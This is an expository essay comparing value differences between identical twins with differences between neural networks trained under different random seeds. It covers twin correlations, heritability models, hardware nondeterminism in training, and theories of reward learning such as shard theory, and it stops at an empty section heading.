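# Differences in values between identical twins and between neural networks trained with different random seeds

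## What twin correlations and random seeds measure

If two learners have the same reward function, will they end up with the same values? A reward function is a rule that scores what a learner does, and those scores drive its learning. Engineers supply the reward function in machine learning, and some researchers propose that innate brain circuits play this part in people, making sugar pleasant, burns painful and the approval of friends welcome. Values are what a person or system stably prefers and pursues. For a person, these could be a faith, a political cause or a line of work, and for a program, they are the outcomes its behaviour reliably steers toward.

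Reward shapes values, but two people with the same reward function can still end up with different values. Steven Byrnes's *Heritability: Five Battles*, an essay on how to read twin research, gives the example of a person who never discovers a hobby they would have loved, such as needlework. If two people's brains would reward needlework equally, but one learns it from her aunt and the other never tries it, only the first will have a passion for it forty years later, and their reward functions will not explain the difference. Byrnes calls this incomplete exploration, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

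Neural networks can learn different goals even when their training experience is the same. Suppose engineers train a simulated robot by giving it a point each time it reaches a charging pad, and every pad in the training rooms is green. A robot that heads for charging pads and a robot that heads for green things will earn the same points in those rooms. In a room with a grey pad and a green rug, the first robot will go to the pad and the second to the rug. That room is out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data included no rooms like it.

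A clean test of the question would return one learner to its starting state and have it learn again under the same reward. This can't be done with a person, and the closest natural substitute is a pair of identical (monozygotic) twins. They develop from one fertilised egg and start with almost exactly the same DNA, though Byrnes cites a study that counted about 360 mutations separating the average pair. If genes build the brain's reward circuits, identical twins should have very nearly the same reward function, but this is an inference, because nobody can yet determine a reward function by examining a brain. Neural networks require less inference, because engineers can repeat a training run (one complete training of a network from start to finish) with the same data and scoring rule and change only the random seed, the number that determines the run's random choices. The result is then about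 networks, and applying it to people requires a further argument.

### Twin correlations and the A, C and E shares

To find out how alike twins are, researchers give both members of many pairs the same test or questionnaire and correlate their scores. A correlation of 0 means that one twin's score predicts the other's no better than a stranger's would, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other's exactly. Twin researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between pairs rather than within them. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between twins is therefore √(1 − r) times the typical difference between strangers. When r is 0.5, the typical difference between twins is still 71% of that between strangers.

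Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences between the population's members. It equals V<sub>G</sub>/V<sub>P</sub>, the trait's genetic variance divided by its total variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the population's mean. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *How to estimate heritability*, distinguish narrow-sense from broad-sense heritability. Narrow-sense heritability counts only additive effects, in which each gene raises or lowers the trait by a fixed amount. Broad-sense heritability also counts effects that depend on particular combinations of genes.

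Researchers cannot observe these shares directly, so they work back from two correlations, one for identical twins (rMZ) and one for fraternal, or dizygotic, twins (rDZ), who on average share half of the genetic variants that differ between people. The standard model splits the variation into additive genes (A), shared environment (C, for "common"), which covers non-genetic influences that make people raised together more alike, and non-shared environment (E), which covers everything that makes identical twins raised together differ. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* starts from what each kind of twin has in common. Identical twins share all their genes and their home, fraternal twins half their genes and their home:

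rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling gives A = 2(rMZ − rDZ). Substituting that into the first line gives C = 2rDZ − rMZ. The three shares add up to 1, so E = 1 − rMZ.

If a trait has rMZ = 0.5 and rDZ = 0.25, then A = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, C = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and E = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Half the variation is associated with genes, none with the shared home, and half with whatever makes identical twins differ. Byrnes gives this as the rough pattern for adult traits in developed countries, with exceptions such as religious affiliation. The table compares this case with two variations on it and with the encyclopedia's example, height.

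| Case | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Worked case | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fraternal twins more alike | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fraternal twins less alike | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

The bottom row cannot be literally true, because no influence can account for a negative share of the variation. The negative value appears when a trait depends on combinations of genes. Fraternal twins share about half their genes but only about a quarter of the *pairs* of genes, so they resemble each other less than the formula predicts. This makes the estimate of A too high and puts C below zero. Douglas Falconer, the geneticist the formula is named after, rejected it because it ignores such effects.

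The model also assumes that people choose partners at random. If people tend to choose partners similar to themselves, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and some genetic influence is counted as C. Another assumption is that identical twins do not live in more similar surroundings than fraternal twins merely because they are identical. If they do, Barry and colleagues warn, environmental resemblance is counted as genetic and inflates heritability. Researchers can check this assumption by studying twins whose parents are wrong about which kind they are. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks such checks show that the assumption is at least reasonable, and advises against obsessing over the second decimal place.

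Much of this dispute doesn't affect the question about reward and values. E stays at 0.5 in all three of the lower rows because it depends only on the correlation between identical twins. Half the variation therefore remains among people who share a genome and a home. Real differences may account for only part of that half, because E also includes measurement error.

### Twins reared apart

A second design needs no fraternal twins and instead uses reared-apart twins, identical twins who were separated early in life and raised in different homes. Each twin's score can be written as the sum of G, the part associated with their shared genome, and a part that comes from that twin's own surroundings. If the twins' surroundings are uncorrelated with each other and with G, the covariance of their scores is V<sub>G</sub>, and dividing it by V<sub>P</sub> gives broad-sense heritability. That ratio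 is the correlation between the twins' scores, so the correlation estimates heritability directly. Squaring it to get "variance explained" would be a mistake here, because both scores are effects of the same cause rather than one being the cause of the other.

The best-known study of this kind is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which the psychologist Thomas Bouchard led from 1979 to 2000. In *Sources of human psychological differences*, Bouchard and colleagues (1990) attributed about 70% of the variation in IQ to genetic differences. They also reported that identical twins reared apart were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as identical twins reared together, which would mean that growing up in the same home adds little to their similarity.

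Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart" IQ Study*, disputes nearly all of this. The Minnesota team had planned to use fraternal twins reared apart as a control group but left their correlations out of the 1990 paper. Joseph argues that in figures from the fuller sample, the difference between the identical and fraternal IQ correlations was not statistically significant. Joseph also questions whether the twins were really reared apart. In the three earlier studies that published case histories, covering 75 identical pairs, a third of the pairs had separated at twelve months or later, three quarters had contact while growing up, and in more than half at least one twin went to live with a relative. The Minnesota twins appear to have been more separated, with an average of about five months together before separation and some thirty years apart before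 their first reunion. But their total contact ranged from 1 week to 1,233 weeks, and most were volunteers who had come forward after media coverage.

Bouchard (2023), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, replied that Joseph's case against the earlier studies relies on discredited sources and that the listed biases do not support the argument against the Minnesota study. Bouchard had conceded long before that twins "are not literally separated at birth, randomly assigned to homes", as a true experiment would require.

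Most of the flaws Joseph lists (contact, similar homes, the same birth year, volunteers who come forward because they are alike) would raise the correlation between twins reared apart, while measurement error would lower it. Measurement error aside, the correlation is therefore more likely to overstate the effect of a shared genome than to understate it. Horvath and Fabricant's *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart* (2025) also supports this view. They sorted 87 pairs by how different the twins' schooling had been. According to ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals*, the gap in IQ grew with the gap in schooling, reaching about 15 points in the most dissimilar group, which is near what one would expect of strangers. That group had only ten pairs, so the figure could easily change with more data, and the study measured IQ rather than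 values.

### Figures about a population

All of these numbers describe variation within a population, not how far genes cause a trait in any one person. Byrnes gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes build arms, but the heritability of arm number is low because nearly everyone has two and most of the exceptions probably come from accidents. A trait can also be heritable without having its own organ, as divorce is.

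Heritability also depends on the population. Suppose genetic differences contribute 50 units of variance to a trait and environmental differences another 50, so that heritability is 0.5. If all the children then had much the same food and schooling, and the environmental part fell to 25, heritability would rise to 50/75, or 0.67, with no change in their genes. *Heritability of children's Secure Base Script Knowledge in middle childhood*, a twin study of attachment, points out that samples in its field lean toward white middle-class families, and that such uniform surroundings by themselves make the genetic share look larger.

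Nearly everyone dislikes pain and enjoys company. If the human genome builds much the same reward system in everybody, that system could shape almost everything people want and still add almost nothing to the heritability of any value, because strangers already share most of it. A twin correlation measures how much more alike twins are than strangers, so a correlation of 0.5 for a political attitude does not mean that genes supply half of the attitude, or that the reward function leaves the other half undetermined.

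The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised a deeper objection in 1974. Genes and surroundings interact and are correlated, so the variance does not divide cleanly into a part for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a basketball example from the economist William Dickens and the political scientist James Flynn. If two tall, athletic identical twins are separated at birth, coaches in two different towns may pick both for training. Both become good players, and the correlation between twins reared apart counts the effect of the coaching as genetic. Something similar could happen with values if a shared temperament led separated twins into similar company. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, though the philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability at length. In the interview *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*,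 Turkheimer calls behaviour heritable only "in the statistical as opposed to the literal genetic sense". *Genetic influences on diet in young Swedish adults* likewise cautions that its estimates are shares of variance, not causal effects.

### What a random seed fixes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that run from thousands in a toy network to hundreds of billions or more in a large language model. Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples, runs them through the network and scores the result, either with a loss (a measure of error, to bring down) or with a reward (to bring up). It then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would improve the score, and makes that change. For a loss L, each step is

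θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss climbs fastest on that batch, and η for a small step size. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times, often reshuffling the data after each full pass.

The random choices in this procedure come from a pseudo-random generator, a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so it fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) also includes the random alterations used to enlarge a dataset, such as cropping or flipping an image. If nothing else varied, two runs with the same starting weights and the same batches would produce identical networks, as *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020)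 explains.

In practice, the hardware usually introduces variation too. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most training happens, splits a long sum among many small units and may combine the pieces in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed? (2026)* describes the same effect in finished models, where researchers have found that language models can give varying results even at settings that are supposed to be deterministic.

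The seed doesn't control any of this. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, the effect on a single operation was 0.003%. Engineers using the software library they examined could switch the effect off by giving up about 15% in speed, but could not control it with a seed. Even the random numbers that the seed does control depend on the machine. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five GPU models given the same seed all drew the same random numbers for requests of up to 40,960 values. At 40,961, the oldest GPU drew different numbers from the rest.

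Even a discrepancy of 0.003% matters. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), researchers held constant everything they could. Repeated runs on a CPU agreed on every prediction, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks disagreed on a significant share of cases. The researchers call this hardware effect unavoidable. That seems too strong, because Summers and Dinneen describe a way to turn it off, though many engineers will not accept the loss of speed.

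In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and then trained both under identical conditions, with the same batches in the same order and no hardware noise. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions, but later a change of the same size was not. Networks that had already gone through pre-training, an earlier round of general training, were orders of magnitude more stable, though more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable again. Both copies ended at about the same level of performance. The researchers measured the distance between the networks' weights, the similarity of their internal activity, and how far the loss rises along a straight line from one network to the other, but two networks can differ on all three measures and still have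 the same preferences.

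## What theories of reward and learning predict about identical twins

Twin correlations can be evidence for or against a theory of values only if the theory predicts something about twins. Most of the theories below began as accounts of how brains learn and seldom include an explicit prediction about twins, so deriving one takes some work. The most relevant results are how similar identical twins are as adults and whether growing up in the same home makes them more similar.

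### Relearning throughout life

Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain's learning systems with AI safety in mind, holds two beliefs that many people think contradict each other. The first is that genes predict a good deal of adult personality, while parenting within the ordinary range has little lasting effect. The second is that people acquire their goals and preferences during their lives by reinforcement learning (RL), starting with a random model of the world and a random sense of what is worth doing. The second belief sounds like B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes argues that it naturally leads to the first.

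The argument depends on which of two theories of learning is right. In "RL with continuous learning", people keep adjusting their habits until they suit their innate reward function in their current surroundings. A girl settles into one set of habits around her parents and another around her friends, and as an adult she settles into whatever habits suit her then. In "RL learn-then-get-stuck", a child picks up patterns of thought and behaviour and keeps them for life, whatever happens afterwards.

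A textbook learning rule shows where the stories part. Let V be a person's estimate of how rewarding an activity is, and r the reward that the person's brain gives for it. Each try moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward:

V<sub>new</sub> = V + α(r − V)

After n tries, the remaining error is (1 − α)<sup>n</sup> times the original error. Suppose identical twins would enjoy choir singing equally, except that one had a delightful first rehearsal and the other a humiliating one. If α is 0.1 and both keep singing, 44 more rehearsals will shrink the gap between their estimates to about 1% of its starting size. If the humiliated twin never goes back, the bad impression can last for life. Byrnes's picture of the brain is more complicated, but whether people keep trying things matters there too.

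Byrnes thinks that they mostly do. Over a long life, people move house, change jobs, make new friends and fall in love, and each change leads them to try habits they missed or disliked as children. Byrnes calls this "shaking the jar" and offers three kinds of evidence for it. The effects of parenting on a child's beliefs and behaviour tend to fade by adulthood. Whole populations change, as Americans did over gay marriage and mobile phones. And people can have very different personalities with their families and their friends.

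Of these reasons, changes in public opinion are weaker evidence than the fading of parental influence, because they come partly from younger people replacing older ones, which could happen even if adults never changed their views. But the evidence on parental influence comes from the same kind of research that would later be used to test the theory. Byrnes shaped the account to fit those results, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Byrnes also concedes that there are exceptions, such as regional accents, which usually last a lifetime, and childhood phobias, which sometimes do.

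On this account, parents have little control over a child's rewards even while the child lives at home. In Byrnes's illustration, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded at the moment of defiance, perhaps 3,000 times a day, while a parent gives praise only a few times a day. The child may not like the praise, and it may follow a misdeed that the parent didn't notice. *Heritability: Five Battles* describes parents as characters in a child's training environment rather than as the child's trainers. Children choose whom to admire and copy, often slightly older children. Byrnes admits that nobody yet knows what kind of innate reward function could make defiance enjoyable.

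On this theory, people's reward functions differ, and these differences are heritable and a major reason why adult personality is heritable. Identical twins should then develop similar habits wherever their surroundings offer similar choices, and growing up in the same home should add little to their similarity as adults. Identical twins reared apart should also grow more alike as they get older, at least in matters that most adults eventually encounter, because people can't be drawn to an idea before they come across it. Byrnes imagines a girl whose reward function would make authoritarian politics appealing, but who had a sheltered childhood and can't become an authoritarian until she encounters the idea.

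If twins do converge, it may be because they share a build rather than a reward function, as when coaches pick tall twins for basketball. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay points out that people whose genes make them small and weak have more to fear from aggressive people and rough sports, so they may learn to be more anxious.

### Mandela's twin

In 2025, a correspondent argued to Byrnes that a good reward function can't guarantee a well-behaved AI, just as gene editing can't guarantee that a baby will become the next Nelson Mandela. Byrnes replied that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and that twins raised by different families in different towns of the same country are about as similar as twins raised together. But he would expect an identical twin of Mandela who had spent his entire life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, to have quite different goals and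 behaviour from Mandela's.

So even on the theory most favourable to convergence, a person's values are roughly determined by the reward function together with the surroundings in which the person ends up living. In the same exchange, Byrnes gave the example of a mouse that has learned to get excited at the smell of cheese because eating cheese usually follows. If food stops following the smell, the mouse soon unlearns the excitement. Its behaviour depends on its innate rewards and current surroundings, and hardly at all on how it grew up.

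The two theories of learning make the same prediction about a twin who stays in the Amazon, but different predictions about one who moves to Johannesburg at thirty. If people keep learning throughout life, he would drift towards Mandela's outlook over the following decades, though he would lack Mandela's education and friends. If values become hard to change by adulthood, he would keep most of the values he arrived with. Studies of twins reared apart rarely test anything close to this, because most separated twins grow up in the same country.

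### The half that remains

If identical twins converge, the half of the variation that remains among them needs explaining. Besides measurement error, Byrnes takes two main causes from Scott Alexander's *Non-Shared Environment Doesn't Just Mean Schools And Peers* (2016). One is luck. For example, one twin may have a friend who introduces that twin to a wonderful job and a spouse. The other is biology, which differs between twins because of new mutations and random events in development and in the immune system.

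Byrnes's theory can accommodate differences between twins that come from biological variation or from one twin's lucky job. Biological variation may leave the twins with slightly different reward functions, which would make them an imperfect test of the theory. A lucky job puts the twins in different surroundings, which the theory allows to produce different values. Neither explanation requires the twins' pasts to keep influencing them after their circumstances have become the same.

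*Heritability: Five Battles* also describes cases in which the past does matter. Some are defaults that people pick up early and rarely revisit, such as a nominal religion or a political party. Others come from incomplete exploration, as when a person has never tried needlework. Byrnes limits incomplete exploration to unusual options, because by adulthood everyone has had some 200,000 hours to try being vain or dishonest and find out whether it suits them.

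Byrnes uses undiscovered options to explain a survey of an online community's readers, in which 72% of the respondents with exactly one sibling were the elder of the two. Genes can't explain why elder siblings joined so much more often, since both siblings draw their genes from the same parents. Byrnes suggests that younger children with a taste for obscure communities spend their teens copying an older sibling's more ordinary interests, and some never find what they would have loved. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, but if it is right, the order in which people meet their options can decide what they care about for decades.

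This is path dependence, in which a learner's final state depends on the route it took as well as on its objective and surroundings. In the choir example, the reward r was the same for both twins, but rewards often grow with practice. A twin who has sung for ten years can sight-read and has friends among the altos, so that twin enjoys another evening of singing more than the one who took up chess would. Both may be right about what they would enjoy most on a given evening, and they may never become more alike even if both keep learning.

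Identical twins may also share a general tendency but direct it at different things. A commenter on *Heritability: Five Battles* recalls older children spreading a rumour about a man who kidnapped children. The rumour terrified the commenter and still caused some anxiety in adulthood, while less anxious children probably soon forgot it. The commenter suspects that something else would have been just as frightening in another neighbourhood. Identical twins raised in different neighbourhoods might therefore score the same on a test of anxiety but fear different things. They would then look more alike on a questionnaire about broad traits than on a list of what each one fears or loves.

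### Shard theory

Shard theory gives personal history a larger role. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose that values develop from fairly crude reward circuits through the particular events that activate them. In their example, a person's reward centre activates at the sight of a friend's smile. The brain then assigns credit, meaning it strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts become a "shard", an influence on decisions that activates in certain contexts, in this case when there is a chance to see friends.

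David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a research programme that aims to explain how a learner's reinforcement schedule, meaning which rewards it received and when, relates to the values it ends up with. The programme covers both people and artificial learners.

Turner summarizes one of the theory's main ideas as "reward is not the optimization target". Reward strengthens whatever thoughts preceded it, and this can happen without the learner wanting reward. Byrnes agrees and gives the example of a woman named Carol who is considering cocaine. What she does depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her at that moment. She may decline even if cocaine would give her a great deal of reward and she knows that it would.

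A difference in values between twins can persist because each twin's current values determine which rewards they receive next. Suppose Carol's identical twin tried cocaine at a party and now craves it. Carol cares about staying sober, so she refuses the drug and never receives the reward that would have changed her. The twins still have identical reward functions and would probably react to the drug in much the same way. Friendship can work similarly, since someone who enjoys company arranges more of it and so has more chances to be rewarded for it.

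How strongly such loops hold people in place is an open question. One reader of Byrnes's 2023 essay argued that nobody is strictly locked in, because a space with very many dimensions has few dead ends, but that the space may be too large to cross in a lifetime. In a study of sixty-year-old twins, such slow movement would look much the same as being stuck. Pope has also described an opposing force. A newly created artificial learner acts at random, and its behaviour reflects its reward function more and more as training proceeds. Human reward circuits also keep acting throughout life, so they could pull twins back together after their experiences had driven them apart.

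Because the theory includes both forces, it predicts no particular twin correlation. Pope's rough guess, made before looking closely at the research, was that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Defenders of the theory have said that it does not rule out large classes of values, and that the best way to refute it is to attack its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. The theory does imply that a person's present values are sensitive to past reinforcement, so twins whose early rewards differed should differ later, even if they now live in similar surroundings. If careful studies found that such pairs differed no more than other pairs, the theory could still hold, but past reinforcement would matter much less than its proponents suggest.

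*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a self-described speculative essay that draws on both Byrnes and shard theory, places more weight on language. It describes human values as mainly linguistic concepts that people learn largely from the words around them, and that become tied to behaviour partly through reward. If so, identical twins raised among people with different moral vocabularies should differ most in the abstract causes they support, and less in their taste for food or company. Twins raised in different towns of the same country would be a weak test of this, because they hear much the same language.

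### What a genome can specify

Pope and Turner assume that genes supply only crude reward circuits. Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) gives the main argument for this. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. Training will probably give it a concept of a tree, but nobody can say before training which of its internal circuits will hold that concept, so the engineers can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. Likewise, a child will eventually learn what death is, but nobody can say beforehand which neurons will encode the idea, so genes can't wire those neurons to fear.

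Turner applies the argument to thoughts about family, cheating on a partner, seeking power and who has higher status. The argument does not apply to the senses in the same way, because nerve cells in the eye occupy predictable positions. Genes could therefore build a circuit that recognises a cute face from those cells' signals and releases reward. Genes could also set how the brain learns in general and how fast each region learns.

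Genes could specify a circuit that detects a learned concept if that concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner objects that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them. If caring about others depended on that circuit, people born blind would lose an important source of it, and Turner thinks it more likely that no such circuit exists. Turner at first put the chance that evolution had found another way to detect thoughts about other people below 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at about 8%, then lowered it to 3% after reading arguments from the 1950s about animal behaviour. One concerned newly hatched chicks, whose pecking looks innate but develops partly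 from movements they make inside the egg.

Those odds seem overconfident, because commenters on the essay proposed workable ways around the obstacle. In imprinting, a crude innate detector can direct a young animal towards roughly the right object at the right age, and a more accurate learned concept then takes over. Genes can also use signals from inside the body. Animals regulated hunger and sought mates long before they had large brains, and a newer learning system could attach its concepts to those older controls. Both proposals still rely on learning, but they give genes more ways to guide it than a cute-face detector would.

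The human genome is also too small to specify each synapse (a connection between brain cells) separately, which favours learning. It has about 3 billion base pairs, while the brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, or more than 30,000 for every base pair. But a short program can produce a long and orderly output, so the size difference limits how much independent detail genes can supply and doesn't show that they leave values undetermined.

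If Turner is right, identical twins inherit the same crude rewards and the same settings for learning, but not an opinion about abortion or devotion to a football club. Any resemblance on such matters must come from similar temperaments responding to a shared culture. The twins also start with different neural connections. Genes may determine which brain regions connect and how densely, but much of the fine wiring is random.

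That random draw could matter even if the twins' experiences were identical. Adults might praise both children whenever they share toys, and one child might come to care about other people's happiness while the other comes to care about praise. The two robots similarly learned different goals from the same green charging pads. This is called underspecification, which means that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. The twins would behave alike at home but differ when they could be generous and nobody was watching.

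### Do heritable values refute a near-blank slate?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory comes close to the blank-slate view of the mind. He argued that every blank-slate theory allows for a few innate pleasures and attributes the rest to experience. Yet behaviour geneticists find moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values, and for tastes in food and in partners. Miller added that heritability often rises with age, whereas it should fall if genes act mostly before birth and experience then takes over. He also pointed to brain imaging, which finds genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex and not only in the deeper regions that handle reward. Finally, he argued that genes could build a fear of death without locating a finished concept in an adult brain, just as they build hearts and immune systems through long chains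 of development that no one fully understands.

Pope was surprised to be read as defending a blank slate, and replied that simple reward circuits can lead to very complex values and need not be the same in everyone. Breeders could not have produced tame foxes, for example, if the reward circuits of foxes did not vary. If such circuits are heritable, the values they produce will be heritable too. Heritable differences in learning settings would have a similar effect. Turner pointed out that mathematical ability is heritable, although evolution is unlikely to have encoded mathematics in the genome. People may differ genetically in how quickly certain brain regions learn, or in how strongly curiosity drives them, and so end up with different abilities and interests.

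If people need years to find the ways of living that suit them, genetic differences in reward will show more in adults than in children. Byrnes adds that the reward function itself changes as the body matures, most obviously at puberty. Pope and Byrnes also both distinguish the overall plan of a brain region's wiring from what the region learns. Similarly, engineers decide which layers of a neural network connect to which, but the network still starts from random weights and has to learn everything from training.

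These replies rebut the claim that heritable values refute shard theory. They would fail for a version of shard theory in which everyone had the same reward circuits and learning settings, but Pope rejects that version. Miller's comparison with the heart is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a precise result does not require a precise blueprint. Turner replied that evolution has certainly selected people who avoid death and favour their own group, and that the dispute is over how genes bring this about. By then, the two sides agreed on most of the observable behaviour.

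Heritability figures therefore can't show which theory is right, because both predict heritability well above zero. Differences within identical pairs are more useful. If genes guide the development of values as they do that of a heart, identical twins should have similar values despite quite different histories of reward, and any differences should look like small random errors in development. If values develop from particular rewards, the differences should be larger and should depend on what happened to each twin. The table lists the predictions for adult twins, ignoring measurement error.

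| Account | Prediction for identical twins | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous learning (Byrnes) | Twins in one culture converge, whether or not they shared a home; twins in very different cultures do not | Large, lasting differences over things both twins have tried at length in similar surroundings |
| Learn-then-get-stuck | Twins reared apart stay less alike than twins reared together | Twins reared apart become as alike as twins reared together |
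| Shard theory with strong path dependence (Pope and Turner) | Different early rewards lead to different adult values, even in similar surroundings | Twins with different early rewards end up no further apart than other pairs |
| Values that genes guide closely (Miller) | Twins stay close despite different histories of reward | Large gaps that follow each twin's experience |
| Underspecification | Twins with the same experience behave alike in familiar situations and differ in new ones | Twins agree as closely in new situations as in familiar ones |

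## Surveys of identical twins on attitudes, religion and values

In most surveys of political, religious and moral attitudes, the scores of identical twins correlate at between 0.3 and 0.6, though some results fall outside that range. Researchers disagree about how much of the resemblance comes from genes and how much from a shared home. The size and source of the resemblance are both relevant to the theories of learning above, which differ over how similar identical twins should end up and whether growing up together should make them more similar.

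### From correlations to disagreements

Besides setting the typical gap between twins at √(1 − r) times that between strangers, a correlation gives the chance that twins take the same side. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), both twins fall on the same side of the median, the score that splits the population in half, with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. When r is 0.5, the arcsine is π/6, so the probability is 1/2 + 1/6, or two thirds.

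| Twin correlation | Typical gap, compared with strangers | Pairs on the same side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, one pair of identical twins in three disagrees on a question that divides the population evenly, compared with one pair of strangers in two.

Twins agree more often on questions where most people hold the same view, but so do strangers. Suppose that 80% of people favour a policy, and that each person's answer depends on an underlying leaning that follows a bell curve. Two strangers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and identical twins whose leanings correlate at 0.5 will agree about 77% of the time. If one twin opposes the policy, though, the chance that the other also opposes it is only about 44%. That is more than twice the rate in the population,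 but most twins who oppose the policy still have a twin who favours it.

### Separated twins on religion and authority

By 1990, the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart had given more than 100 sets of separated twins and triplets, both identical and fraternal, a week of psychological and physiological tests. A blood bank compared the twins' blood groups and proteins, and later their DNA, to establish which pairs were identical. The chance of mistaking a fraternal pair for an identical one was below one in a thousand. The team also tested many of the twins' spouses, which let it measure how much people tend to marry others like themselves.

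The team's best-known claim about attitudes, made in *Sources of human psychological differences*, is that identical twins reared apart were about as similar as those reared together. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*, published in 1990, gives more detail on religion. It covers 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs reared apart, who completed five scales measuring religious values, fundamentalist belief, and interest in religion as a pastime or an occupation. The researchers also gave two of the scales to 458 identical and 363 fraternal pairs reared together. Genetic differences accounted for about half the variation on all five scales, which corresponds to a correlation near 0.5 for identical twins reared apart, in the middle of the usual range.

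Nine years later, the same study produced lower figures with a different questionnaire. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness*, Bouchard, McGue and colleagues distinguished intrinsically religious people, who live their religion, from extrinsically religious people, who use it for other ends. Statements measuring intrinsic religiousness included trying to live by one's beliefs and having often sensed God's presence, while those measuring extrinsic religiousness included going to a place of worship to make friends and praying mainly for relief and protection. The twins rated each statement on a nine-point scale from very strong disagreement to very strong agreement.

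Among 35 identical pairs reared apart, the correlation was 0.37 for intrinsic religiousness and 0.24 for extrinsic religiousness, both below the usual range. The typical gap between twins was 79% of the gap between strangers on the first scale and 87% on the second. Both figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the intrinsic correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.63, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 61% to 98% of the gap between strangers. The extrinsic questions also fitted together poorly as a scale, which makes any two people look less alike.

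In 37 fraternal pairs reared apart, the correlation for intrinsic religiousness was 0.20, about half the figure for identical twins, as a simple genetic account predicts. But for extrinsic religiousness it was 0.38, higher than the figure for identical twins. The estimated heritability of extrinsic religiousness was still 0.39, because the statistical model assumed that only genes make separated twins alike. Bouchard and colleagues call that result "tentative at best". For both scales, a model with genes fitted significantly better than one without, but the fit of the model without genes was not quite poor enough to reject it.

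Results were stronger for right-wing authoritarianism, psychologists' term for a preference for obedience to authority and strict adherence to convention. *Authoritarianism revisited* (McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues, 1999) compared 39 identical and 38 fraternal pairs reared apart with 423 identical and 434 fraternal pairs reared together. Genetic factors accounted for about 50% of the variation and non-shared environment for 35%. If that 35% includes measurement error, as it does in the standard model, identical twins reared together correlated at about 0.65, above the usual range. Similarity in cognitive ability did not explain the resemblance. Bouchard's group also estimated the heritability of conservatism, measured on a 28-item scale, at 0.56 among twins reared apart, compared with an average of 0.46 for the personality scales of the California Psychological Inventory among twins reared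 apart and together.

Genes and non-shared environment leave about 15% of the variation in authoritarianism unexplained. McCourt and colleagues could attribute this remainder either to the shared home or to the tendency of authoritarians to marry each other, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically. If the shared home is responsible, its effects last well into adulthood, and identical twins should correlate at about 0.65 when reared together and 0.50 when reared apart. If the parents' choice of partner is responsible, the two correlations should be the same.

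There are too few separated pairs (39) to settle this by comparing the two groups of identical twins directly. With 39 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.22 to 0.70. The finding that separated twins are "about as similar" as others therefore rules out a large effect of the shared home, but not a moderate one. The Minnesota results fit well with Byrnes's account, in which people keep adjusting to their adult surroundings, but they would also fit a weaker form of the learn-then-get-stuck theory, in which childhood has a modest permanent effect.

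### Late separation, contact and selective reporting

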